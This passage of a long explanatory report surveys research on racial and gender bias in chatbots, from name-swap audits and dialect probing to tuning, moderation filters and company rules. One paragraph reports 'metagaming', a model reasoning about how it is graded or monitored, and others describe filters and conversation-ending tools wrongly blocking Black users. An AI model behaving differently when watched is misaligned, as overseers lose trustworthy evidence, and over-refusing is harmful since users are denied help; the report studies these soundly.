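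Across a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent of reply pairs. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2 per cent for stories, while the other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of tuning that rewards preferred answers.

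Racial stereotypes were generally even rarer, except in travel, where ChatGPT might, for example, recommend an Asian restaurant to somebody with an Asian-sounding name. GPT-4o also rated the replies of one model, GPT-4o mini, on qualities including accuracy, tone and politeness, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

This is good evidence that a user's name alone seldom changes what ChatGPT writes, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT gives everyone equally good care. The messages attributed to Lakisha and Emily were identical, so the test could not detect worse answers to African American English, or to the subjects that people in different groups raise. An average over all requests could also hide a problem in the small share that come from people in distress.

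### How well the grader agreed with people

Eloundou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against those of paid volunteers, using requests from public collections of chats. The volunteers had nearly the same instructions as GPT-4o. For each racial comparison, half of them belonged to each of the two groups. The researchers also tried other companies' models as graders. The table gives some of the correlations with the volunteers' average ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

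| Stereotypes compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and white users | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and white users | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes matched people's ratings closely for gender, fairly well for Black users and poorly for Hispanic users. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain than those for gender, because the rates will be too low if GPT-4o fails to flag stereotypes that people notice.

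Eloundou and colleagues concluded that other companies' models did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did, but Llama's correlation for Hispanic users was twice GPT-4o's. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the checks were small, with only 50 pairs of replies in the one for gender. The difference is still a reason to use more than one grader, particularly since the results for housekeepers in van der Linden and colleagues' audit suggest that stereotypes of Hispanic people matter a great deal in service work.

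### Tests since 2024

OpenAI now reports results from a harder version of the test when it releases some models. This version uses more than 600 prompts that had often led GPT-4o mini to stereotype, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The user gives a name, the model says hello, and the user then asks for something such as a fairytale. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, where lower is better, and the two models before it scored 0.0072 and 0.0093. The differences were not statistically meaningful. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 rates because OpenAI chose the new prompts for their difficulty.

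The newer test compares only male and female names. OpenAI describes the same comparison in its report on the later GPT-5.6 models, again with GPT-4o as the grader. Neither report includes a figure for race, so readers can't tell whether the racial results from 2024 still hold.

Other researchers have looked for differences in how chatbots speak to users. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared career advice for users with different identities. GPT-4 and Llama were equally willing to help everyone, but interaction quality, which includes politeness and expressed confidence, differed systematically. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes a scoring guide that would suit tests of care. A grader labels each answer as supportive, neutral, patronising or dismissive. The guide's example of a patronising answer begins "This is very easy,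 you just need to".

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how large a test needs to be. Researchers write 400 messages from people in distress, each in two versions that differ only in a cue that the writer is Black or white. Raters score the chatbot's replies for empathy from 1 to 5. For each pair, the researchers subtract the score of the reply to the Black writer from the score of the reply to the white writer. The average difference is 0.15 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from pair to pair, is 1.2.

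The standard error shows how far the average is likely to be off by chance. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

1.2 ÷ √400 = 0.06

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average gap of 0.15, from about 0.03 to 0.27. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice what the researchers found. A gap of 0.15 would result if about one reply in seven scored one point lower.

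Suppose they now want to be able to detect a gap of 0.1 with 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five such studies would find the gap if it existed. The calculation adds 0.84, the figure for 80 per cent power, to the 1.96:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,130 pairs

With only 400 pairs, fewer than four in ten studies would detect a true gap of 0.1. Those that did would overestimate it, because an observed gap has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant with that sample size.

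The 1,130 pairs should also come from 1,130 different messages. Sending ten messages 113 times each would give precise results for those ten but a poor estimate of how the chatbot responds to distress in general. Gabriel and colleagues' counterfactual test had eleven posts, and the missing verbs that Rufus handled badly appeared in versions of six questions. Using too few names causes the same problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how models treat start-up founders of different origins. It made 5,400 requests in each run but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

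### What a name signals

Names are convenient for these tests, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can carry cues about ancestry, class and broader culture at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measured this by prompting four models to state what they inferred from the names in its test. All four identified the intended race every time. One also classed 93 per cent of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, while Alibaba's Qwen classed none of them that way. No model classed any white-coded name as lower in status.

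A colder reply to Lakisha than to Emily might therefore reflect race, class or both. This is a serious problem for research on servility, because Wang and colleagues found that poverty made personas more submissive whatever their race. Researchers could give every user the same stated job and income, then check whether the models still associate the names with different social status.

A test may also mistake the effect of an unfamiliar name for the effect of race. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, included pairs of equally common names and replaced Emily with invented words such as "Zephyrox". If Zephyrox changed the results as much as Lakisha did, unfamiliarity alone might explain the effect. This control is imperfect because a reader may not recognise Zephyrox as a name.

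Researchers can also change more than they mean to when they swap names. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) looks for racial bias in how software grades call-centre workers, whose job is to serve others. Its example of a test for gender bias replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the worker's apparent ethnicity.

### Wording, graders and questionnaires

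Small changes in wording can create or remove an effect. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5 simple projects for ece" to "some simple projects for ece", the difference between Ashley's replies and Anthony's disappeared. They also found gender stereotypes about twice as often when Memory supplied the name as when it came from a user-written profile.

Vohra and Ravikiran repeated name tests in hiring, lending and medical triage, following a plan they had filed in advance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for testing so many. Without that correction, 36 independent comparisons with no real differences would have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings affected the results about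 as much as the names did. A finding that depends on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should try several phrasings and report them all.

Models used as graders can also be biased. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 models labelled short biographies that differed only in the person's name, and the labels reflected racial stereotypes. If a grader can see that the user is called Jamal, researchers can't tell whether a low empathy score reflects the chatbot's reply or the grader's bias. They can remove names before grading, but a reply that mentions racism or a hair salon may still reveal who received it. They also need to compare a sample of the grades with grades given by people from the groups concerned.

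Psychologists test a questionnaire on people to check that their answers are consistent and fit how they behave. Those checks don't carry over to a language model, which may have been trained on the questionnaire and articles explaining it. Researchers could reword the items, reverse some so that agreement means the opposite, and see whether the personas with high scores actually give way in conversation.

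A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. On a set of alignment tests, OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, but it found very little in simulations of ordinary use. Those tests didn't concern racial bias, but the result is a reason to test chatbots with messages that resemble real ones rather than with questionnaires.

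### Screenshots and self-descriptions

A viral screenshot, if genuine, shows that a chatbot can produce an answer but not how often it does, because people share the replies that shock them, not the ordinary ones. It may also omit an earlier message, or an instruction saved in the user's profile, that prompted the answer. Researchers can follow up a screenshot by obtaining the whole conversation, repeating the request a few hundred times from new accounts and counting how often the answer recurs.

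A chatbot's statements about its makers, such as Liv's list of mostly white creators, are not evidence of who built it. Getting the same list ten times wouldn't help, because a model can repeat a guess. A journalist who wants to know who built a persona has to ask the company or people who worked there.

### Testing race and care role together

To find out whether a model treats care itself as racialised, researchers need to vary the persona's race and task in the same experiment. They could create women and men who are Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race, and give each persona three kinds of task, which makes 30 combinations. The caring task might be comforting a widower, the service task might be changing a restaurant booking for an impatient customer, and the expert task might be explaining a mortgage.

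For each task, every persona would receive the same messages, in several wordings. Some users would be unfair, for instance by insulting the persona or insisting on something false. Raters who didn't know the persona's race would score warmth and deference separately.

To test for the mammy stereotype, the researchers would measure how much more deferential the Black woman persona is than the white woman persona in caring tasks, and subtract the same gap in expert tasks. The model reproduces a racialised care role only if the racial gap is wider in caring tasks. If the Black woman defers more by the same amount in every task, the model has a racial stereotype that isn't specific to care. If all the personas defer more when caring, the model treats care as servile whoever does it. The service tasks would show whether the racial gap also widens when the work involves waiting on people but not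 comforting them.

Comparing the two gaps takes a lot of data because both are uncertain. If deference scores varied as much as the empathy scores in the invented example, detecting a difference of 0.1 points between the gaps would take about 2,260 pairs of replies for each task, or 4,520 altogether.

A companion experiment could test how users treat the personas. Researchers would randomly assign each user a persona and a task, and script the replies so that the Black and white personas said exactly the same things in each task. Any reliable difference in treatment would then come from users' reactions to the persona. The researchers could record insults, interruptions and impatient demands, and ask users what the assistant's work was worth. If service roles make people treat Black women worse, as Frances-White fears, users should be ruder to the Black woman than to the white woman when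 the task is changing a booking, and the gap should be smaller when the task is explaining a mortgage.

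## How far can tuning remove racial patterns from a chatbot?

Nearly every chatbot that researchers have tested for these patterns had already gone through tuning, the later training that shapes how a model answers. Tuning has made openly racist answers much rarer, but it has done less to reduce the associations that appear when nobody mentions race. Most of the evidence for this concerns racial bias in general rather than care roles.

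### What raters can see

Developers usually start tuning by training the model on requests paired with good answers, which teaches it to answer in the same way. Then people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) explains that developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies for qualities such as safety or helpfulness. Further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well. Another method trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

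A rater can reject only what is visible in the replies on the screen. A reply that calls Black people lazy is easy to reject. But if a story has a housekeeper called Maria, the rater has no reason to object, since many real housekeepers are Hispanic. The pattern appears only across thousands of replies, as it did with the housekeepers in van der Linden and colleagues' audit.

The scoring can also add bias. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on text in African American English. The dialect makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the documents in major training collections, so models have few examples to learn from.

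Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows inevitably from how these models are designed. That seems plausible, since a program that learns which words go together will learn the prejudiced combinations along with the rest. But even if some bias is inevitable, tuning might reduce it a great deal, and only experiments can show how much.

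### Matched guise probing

The best-known experiment is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024). It adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The version for language models, called matched guise probing, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be".

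The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. For a trait such as "lazy", the score is:

score = average of log (probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard English text)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3 per cent after the original tweet and 0.2 per cent after the translation. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. A second pair with these probabilities reversed would give −0.41, so the two pairs would cancel out. An average above zero means that the model links the word more with African American English than with standard English, and an average below zero means the reverse.

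Hofmann and colleagues used nine wordings of the sentence. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The traits came from a series of American studies, starting in 1933, in which people picked the adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white".

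When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4 linked them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". But when only the dialect implied the speaker's race, the strongest links were with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the covert stereotypes were closest to those that people reported in 1933, but even more negative.

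Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could explain the result.

The comparison with 1933 is less convincing. The older studies asked people openly about a named group, so they measured overt views. A fairer comparison would show people the same tweets and ask them about the writers. The lists of adjectives can also sound more extreme than the probabilities behind them. "Rude" can rank near the top because it is slightly more likely after one dialect than the other, even if the model gives it a low probability after both.

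### Which jobs went with which dialect

Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test with 84 occupations. The jobs that the models linked least with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a degree. The jobs they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard, and several in entertainment, such as singer and comedian. The average score for a job was −0.046. If the score uses natural logarithms, a typical job was about 4.5 per cent less likely after African American English than after standard English.

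Cook is a service job with an obvious place in the history of domestic work, and psychologist is a well-paid caring job. Soldier and comedian have no particular connection with care. The first two jobs fit Roberts's distinction between menial and spiritual housework, but two jobs are not enough to establish a pattern. Nurse, cleaner, attendant and counsellor were also on the list and would have made a better test, but the article's discussion of the results doesn't mention them.

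Overall, the more strongly the models linked a job with African American English, the less prestige the job had. This relationship explained about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. It was much weaker in GPT-3.5 and not statistically significant there, according to the supplement to the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. GPT-3.5 was the only model tuned with human feedback on which the researchers could run this analysis, because OpenAI did not release all the probabilities for GPT-4. The link with low-prestige jobs is therefore better established for older, untuned models than for chatbots.

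Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to judge imaginary defendants based only on a tweet. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of those who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. They sentenced murderers to death in 27.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English. The test shows that dialect alone can change a decision, although no court would decide a case this way.

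### What human feedback changed

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the top five adjectives from −2, very unfavourable, to 2, very favourable. They also measured how much more strongly each model linked Black people, or speakers of the dialect, with the stereotypes of 1933 than with the other adjectives:

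| Measure | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

(The Nature article prints the first figure without its minus sign, but only the preprint's negative value fits the reported test statistic.)

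Both measures improved significantly when the prompt named race, but neither changed significantly when it gave only the dialect. The gap between overt and covert bias therefore grew because overt bias fell. Hofmann and colleagues warn that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this goes further than their evidence, since the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be chance. Their evidence that covert prejudice grew with model size is better, although larger models were also better at processing the dialect.

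The fall in overt bias matters because many people ask chatbots about racial groups by name. In its test with user names, OpenAI also found far fewer harmful stereotypes after the last stage of tuning than before it.

Testing a model before and after tuning it is more informative than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which may have differed in other ways. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues did this in *Aligning to What?* (2025) with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. They tuned Llama with three methods and Mistral with one of the three, using a public collection of people's choices between more and less harmful replies. Overt bias shifted, but the overall pattern of covert bias barely changed. Training Llama on example answers first made its associations even harder to change.

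Llama's covert pattern linked African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. Barnhart and colleagues' tuning was brief compared with a large company's, and their data was not designed to correct dialect bias. Their result shows that ordinary safety tuning doesn't remove this bias as a side effect, but it doesn't show that tuning aimed at the bias would fail.

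### Do newer models show the same pattern?

In early 2026 Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. The models judged the biographies with different names, as well as short self-introductions in standard and African American English. For each text they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable.

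All 19 models favoured Black names in hiring, by 3 percentage points on average, although no single model's difference was significant. But all 19 rated people as less hireable when they wrote in African American English, by 31 points on average, and 14 of these differences were significant. Törnberg suggests that tuning has corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can replace Emily with Lakisha and compare the scores, but fewer people think to change the dialect.

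Some of the dialect gap may reflect a judgement about formality. All the models also rated the dialect versions as less professional in tone, and many employers would agree, fairly or not. But formality doesn't explain why 16 of the 19 models rated the writers as less intelligent. The study's main weaknesses are that it used only 15 pairs of introductions and that Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules instead of collecting them from speakers.

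In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in Hofmann's 2,019 pairs on twelve traits. All three models gave the standard English versions better scores on most traits, usually by a small or moderate margin. The gaps generally widened when the models were given both versions at once, growing by about half in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks it to score them separately.

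Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gaps in two of the models. This is compatible with Hofmann's results, although they present it as a contradiction, because the two studies used different prompts. Hofmann's overt prompts named a race but included no tweet, so the models had no writing to mark down, while Kondapally's named a dialect and included an example of it. Tuning may have taught models not to insult Black people without teaching them to respect how some Black people write.

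*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) repeated the test on a smaller scale, with 15 pairs of sentences and three models, and found milder results. The models often inferred from African American English that the speaker was working class or had little formal education. But when asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble, they nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects. The harsh verdicts that Hofmann found may therefore have weakened more than the assumptions about class, although this question was much less serious than whether to execute somebody.

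Together, these studies show that dialect bias persisted through several generations of tuning. The most recent OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the studies can't show how the best chatbots of late 2026 would perform.

### Models that pass one test and fail another

Like dialect, word-association tests can get past a model's polite answers. Psychologists have long used these tests to detect implicit bias, meaning associations that people don't express when asked directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted them for eight tuned models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which PNAS published in 2025 under a different title.

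GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. On one set of questions that invited a stereotyped guess, it correctly said it didn't have enough information 98 per cent of the time. But when the researchers told it to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Their score adds the share of the words assigned to each race that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1, so this answer scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum, while random answers would average zero.

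The researchers then asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and to recommend one for a post as an executive and the other for a post as a secretary. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretary post. The prompt required GPT-4 to give each candidate a different job, which a real employer might not do, but GPT-4 could have divided the jobs evenly over many trials.

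The word test is ambiguous because "black" and "white" are also colours. English speakers talk of black moods and white lies, so a model could pair "black" with "horrible" without referring to people. When Bai and colleagues used African and Arab names instead, the bias was smaller but still present. With Asian and Hispanic names, it disappeared.

### How tuning can make a model blind to race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity in *Aligned but Blind* by comparing Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after tuning. They asked the model directly whether it agreed that "black" was related to, for example, a revolver. They also tested it indirectly by asking it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

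Tuning reduced the share of biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent on the direct questions but raised it from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent on the indirect ones, where random matching would give 50 per cent.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues looked inside a smaller version of the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word as a set of numbers. The researchers copied the numbers for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a new prompt asking whether the word referred to race or colour. The untuned model slightly favoured race, while the tuned model clearly favoured colour. Sun and colleagues think that tuning teaches a model to respond carefully when it detects race, and that reading "black" as a colour doesn't trigger this caution.

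Sun and colleagues trained the smaller model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" could have meant colours or races and the answer treated them as races. Most methods for reducing bias do the reverse and try to make a model forget a concept. Biased matches fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent, and biased answers to direct questions also fell. Changing only the early layers reduced bias about as much as changing all of them and did less damage. The model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7 per cent of responses when only the early layers changed, compared with 16.8 per cent when all of them did.

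Whether the original behaviour was racial bias is less clear. If the tuned model treated "black" as a colour, it was matching "guilty" with a colour rather than a race. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the matching task, the tuned model gave biased answers only 38.5 per cent of the time, less often than chance would produce. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that the public will see, but it makes the figure of 91.4 per cent a poor guide to how the model would treat a Black user. The study is more useful for its explanation that a model can be careful about race only when it recognises that race is relevant. A model might also fail to recognise this in a message written in dialect.

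### Avoiding true statements

Teaching a chatbot to avoid generalisations about race may also make it avoid true statements about inequality. In *How should AI talk about us?*, an article in AI & Society, Zhu (2026) warns that caution about generalising can have this effect. Zhu discusses social generics, which are general statements about a social group that don't specify how many of its members they cover. Examples include "Women are bad at maths" and "Black women in America did domestic work for low pay".

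Suppose a student asks why so many home health aides in the United States are women of colour. If a chatbot replies that carers come from all backgrounds, its answer is inoffensive but hides the history the student asked about. A rater who sees only that reply may well approve of it. Phan made a similar complaint about the history that Alexa's voice leaves out.

Zhu's article analyses no data, so it can't show how often chatbots do this. Researchers could measure it by prompting chatbots for both false stereotypes and well-documented inequalities, then checking whether a round of tuning made them repeat the stereotypes less often without making them mention the inequalities less often.

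### Newer methods

In UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, Hofmann's co-author Sharese King says of dialect bias, "we don't have a solution yet". Several methods now look more promising than ordinary feedback, but none has solved the problem.

The most direct method is to train a model to treat matching texts alike. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. The gaps in intelligence and articulation narrowed according to the article's introduction but grew according to its results section. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

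Another method, activation steering, changes the numbers inside a model while it runs and needs no retraining. Sun and colleagues used it to cut biased matches from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, a smaller improvement than their training achieved. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applies it to dialect bias. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

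Many newer chatbots also reason through a problem before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this reduces bias on Bai's word-association task and found that it did in some cases but not others. This is encouraging because companies are adding reasoning anyway, but a customer-service bot that has to reply instantly may not use it.

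Better scores on bias tests should be checked against ordinary use. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in research for the testing company Giskard, say that recent models mostly do very well on the well-known tests. But when they analysed more than 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages, they still found harmful stereotypes, often about groups that face prejudice where the language is spoken.

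### What this implies for care roles

None of these experiments tested whether tuning changes how a model links race with care. The covert stereotypes they found, such as rude, lazy and aggressive, mostly describe people who would make bad carers, nearly the opposite of the devoted mammy figure. The dialect results therefore fit better with Wang and colleagues' finding that models made Black women personas more aggressive than white ones, and suggest that a model might keep speakers of African American English out of caring jobs, at least the respected ones.

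Törnberg's test with names comes closest to measuring care, and its results are mixed. Of the 19 models, 17 rated people with Black names as more nurturing than people with white names, but 18 rated them as less warm. These differences were only 1 or 2 percentage points, and hardly any were significant. Most models rated people with Asian names as slightly less compliant, whereas Wang and colleagues found that Asian personas were more submissive, so how a model describes a group may differ from how it plays a member of that group.

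Tuning may also be badly suited to removing a flattering stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still wrote stereotyped accounts of African Americans' upbringing, but in a more positive tone than real speakers used. The mammy stereotype was also positive in tone. A rater who would reject a story about a lazy Black maid might approve of one about a Black nurse who is endlessly patient and asks for nothing. Tuning also rewards patience and helpfulness in the chatbot itself, whatever its persona, so it could make a servile persona more servile.

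That is a guess, but researchers could test it on models that some companies have released in both untuned and tuned versions. They could run both versions through the experiment that combines a persona's race with caring and expert tasks, adding a few sample conversations so that the untuned model could follow the format. If tuning made the Black woman persona more deferential than the white one only in the caring tasks, it would strengthen the racialised care role that critics want it to remove.

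## What can content policies and design changes fix?

Without waiting for better tuning, companies can change a chatbot's voice, block certain words, publish rules for the chatbot and its users, or sell a different kind of product. Outsiders can see and debate these changes much more easily than they can an association inside a model.

### Voices and defaults

In a 2019 report, UNESCO asked companies to stop making voice assistants female by default and to look into voices that are neither male nor female. It also recommended that assistants discourage sexist insults and identify themselves as non-human from the start.

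Apple has partly done this. By the time the report came out, Siri no longer replied "I'd blush if I could" when a user called it a bitch, but said it didn't know how to respond. In 2021 Apple added two English voices for American users and stopped making a woman's voice the default. Press reports at the time said Black actors had recorded both new voices. In 2022 Apple added another voice that is harder to identify as a man's or a woman's.

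Siri's American users no longer get a woman's voice unless they choose one, but they still give Siri the same orders. Somebody who picks one of the newer voices may like hearing an assistant that sounds like her own family. She may also be giving orders to a servant that sounds Black, which critics of Alexa's whiteness would be unlikely to prefer to one that sounds white. Apple could help show whether the choice matters by publishing how many people pick each voice and whether they insult some voices more than others.

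A gender-neutral voice is also easier to design than a race-neutral one. The makers of Q, a voice released in 2019, set its pitch between the usual ranges for men and women, but race has no such midpoint. If Marino is right that an unmarked dialect counts as white, a voice designed to have no race would sound white. Telling people they are talking to a machine has limits too. Liv's profile said it was an AI, and people still objected to it.

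### Word filters

The simplest way to stop a chatbot from saying something racist is to give it a list of forbidden words. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) asked why chatbots handle discussions of race poorly, and pointed to biased databases, language software that deals mainly with the form of sentences, and opaque deep learning systems.

A word list is an extreme case of focusing on form, because it matches letters and ignores meaning. If the list blocks "Negro", a student can't ask about the National Council of Negro Women by name. But the list would miss "People like you are so good at cleaning", because none of those words is offensive on its own.

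Many companies now use trained classifiers instead, but these can make similar mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to decide that a text was hateful. They flagged too many replies to racism and too much ordinary text about Black, Jewish and Muslim people, but missed hatred in coded language. Websites use these services to screen posts and comments, so the audit doesn't show how often a chatbot such as ChatGPT refuses to discuss race.

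Suppose a Black nurse quotes a patient's insult to a chatbot. If a filter blocks her message, she gets a refusal when she wanted comfort. A looser filter would let her message through, but it would also let through more abuse, and the services were already missing some. Changing how strict the filter is can't fix both errors, because the filter has to distinguish between insulting someone and reporting an insult.

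### What company rules mean by care

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, a standard someone could meet without being fond of the person they serve.

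OpenAI also removed a section telling its models to love humanity, as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is more than a matter of style. Critics who dislike simulated devotion may object less to the removal. But if it makes the models less warm, the people most likely to notice are those who, like João in Brazil, go to a chatbot because they have stopped confiding in anyone else.

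*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The change removes a word for a subordinate, but the model's position is much the same. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should warn users about a likely mistake and then let them make it, which is what a good butler or a good lawyer does.

Anthropic uses warmer language in its constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models. Green notes in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that the constitution refers to genuine care and to attending to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. Anthropic also writes there that Claude's helpfulness should come from "self-assured generosity" rather than "anxious servility", and admits that Claude can't quit and isn't paid.

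Servility is one of the main faults critics find in assistants, so it is useful that Anthropic has rejected it in writing. However, helping out of generosity does not fully answer the criticism, because the mammy figure was also supposed to serve gladly. Unlike slavery's defenders, though, Anthropic openly acknowledges that the arrangement may be unfair.

General values also let businesses that build on these models make many of the decisions about how their chatbots behave, within the limits OpenAI sets. OpenAI's summary of its five values doesn't mention race or stereotypes. A cleaning firm could presumably call its chatbot Rosa, give it a Mexican childhood and have it apologise for everything. A specific rule against racial stereotypes in personas would help prevent this. It would do less about bias that nobody wrote into the instructions, because the rule works only as well as the tuning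 behind it, and tuning has left much covert bias in place.

### Banning cruelty to a chatbot

Anthropic has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. The rule took effect on 12 November, according to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, writes that the rule applies only to users who are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and that it exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

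Anthropic enforces the rule with a tool that it gave two Claude models in August 2025. A model can use it to end a conversation after several refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed, but not when the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Anthropic introduced the tool as part of its work on model welfare, which concerns the possibility that models have interests people can harm.

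SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that a ban on cruelty to a chatbot could protect the chatbot, the user's character, or the people the user meets later. UNESCO was concerned with the last two, and worried that an assistant that has a young woman's voice and puts up with insults teaches users that women should put up with them.

These two concerns call for different rules. UNESCO's concern clearly covers a man who swears at Siri every time it mishears him, but Anthropic's rule would probably allow the same behaviour towards Claude as an expression of frustration. Someone who spends hours tormenting a Claude with no name, voice or gender would break Anthropic's rule, but it is not obvious what this would teach them about women. A rule based on UNESCO's concern would depend on the persona, and would be strictest for one like Emma, whose face and voice belong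 to a real Black woman.

The two reasons also have different weaknesses. Goa reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they are right, Anthropic's reason mostly disappears. UNESCO's reason would be unaffected because it is about people's habits, but it depends on rudeness to machines carrying over to people, and there is little evidence that it does.

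Any such ban could also hurt some users more than others. A model has to judge whether a user is being cruel, and Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 linked African American English with being aggressive and rude. If Claude makes the same association, it might end conversations sooner with speakers of the dialect who are no angrier than anyone else. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has published no figures on how often its models end conversations.

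### Treating users alike or differently

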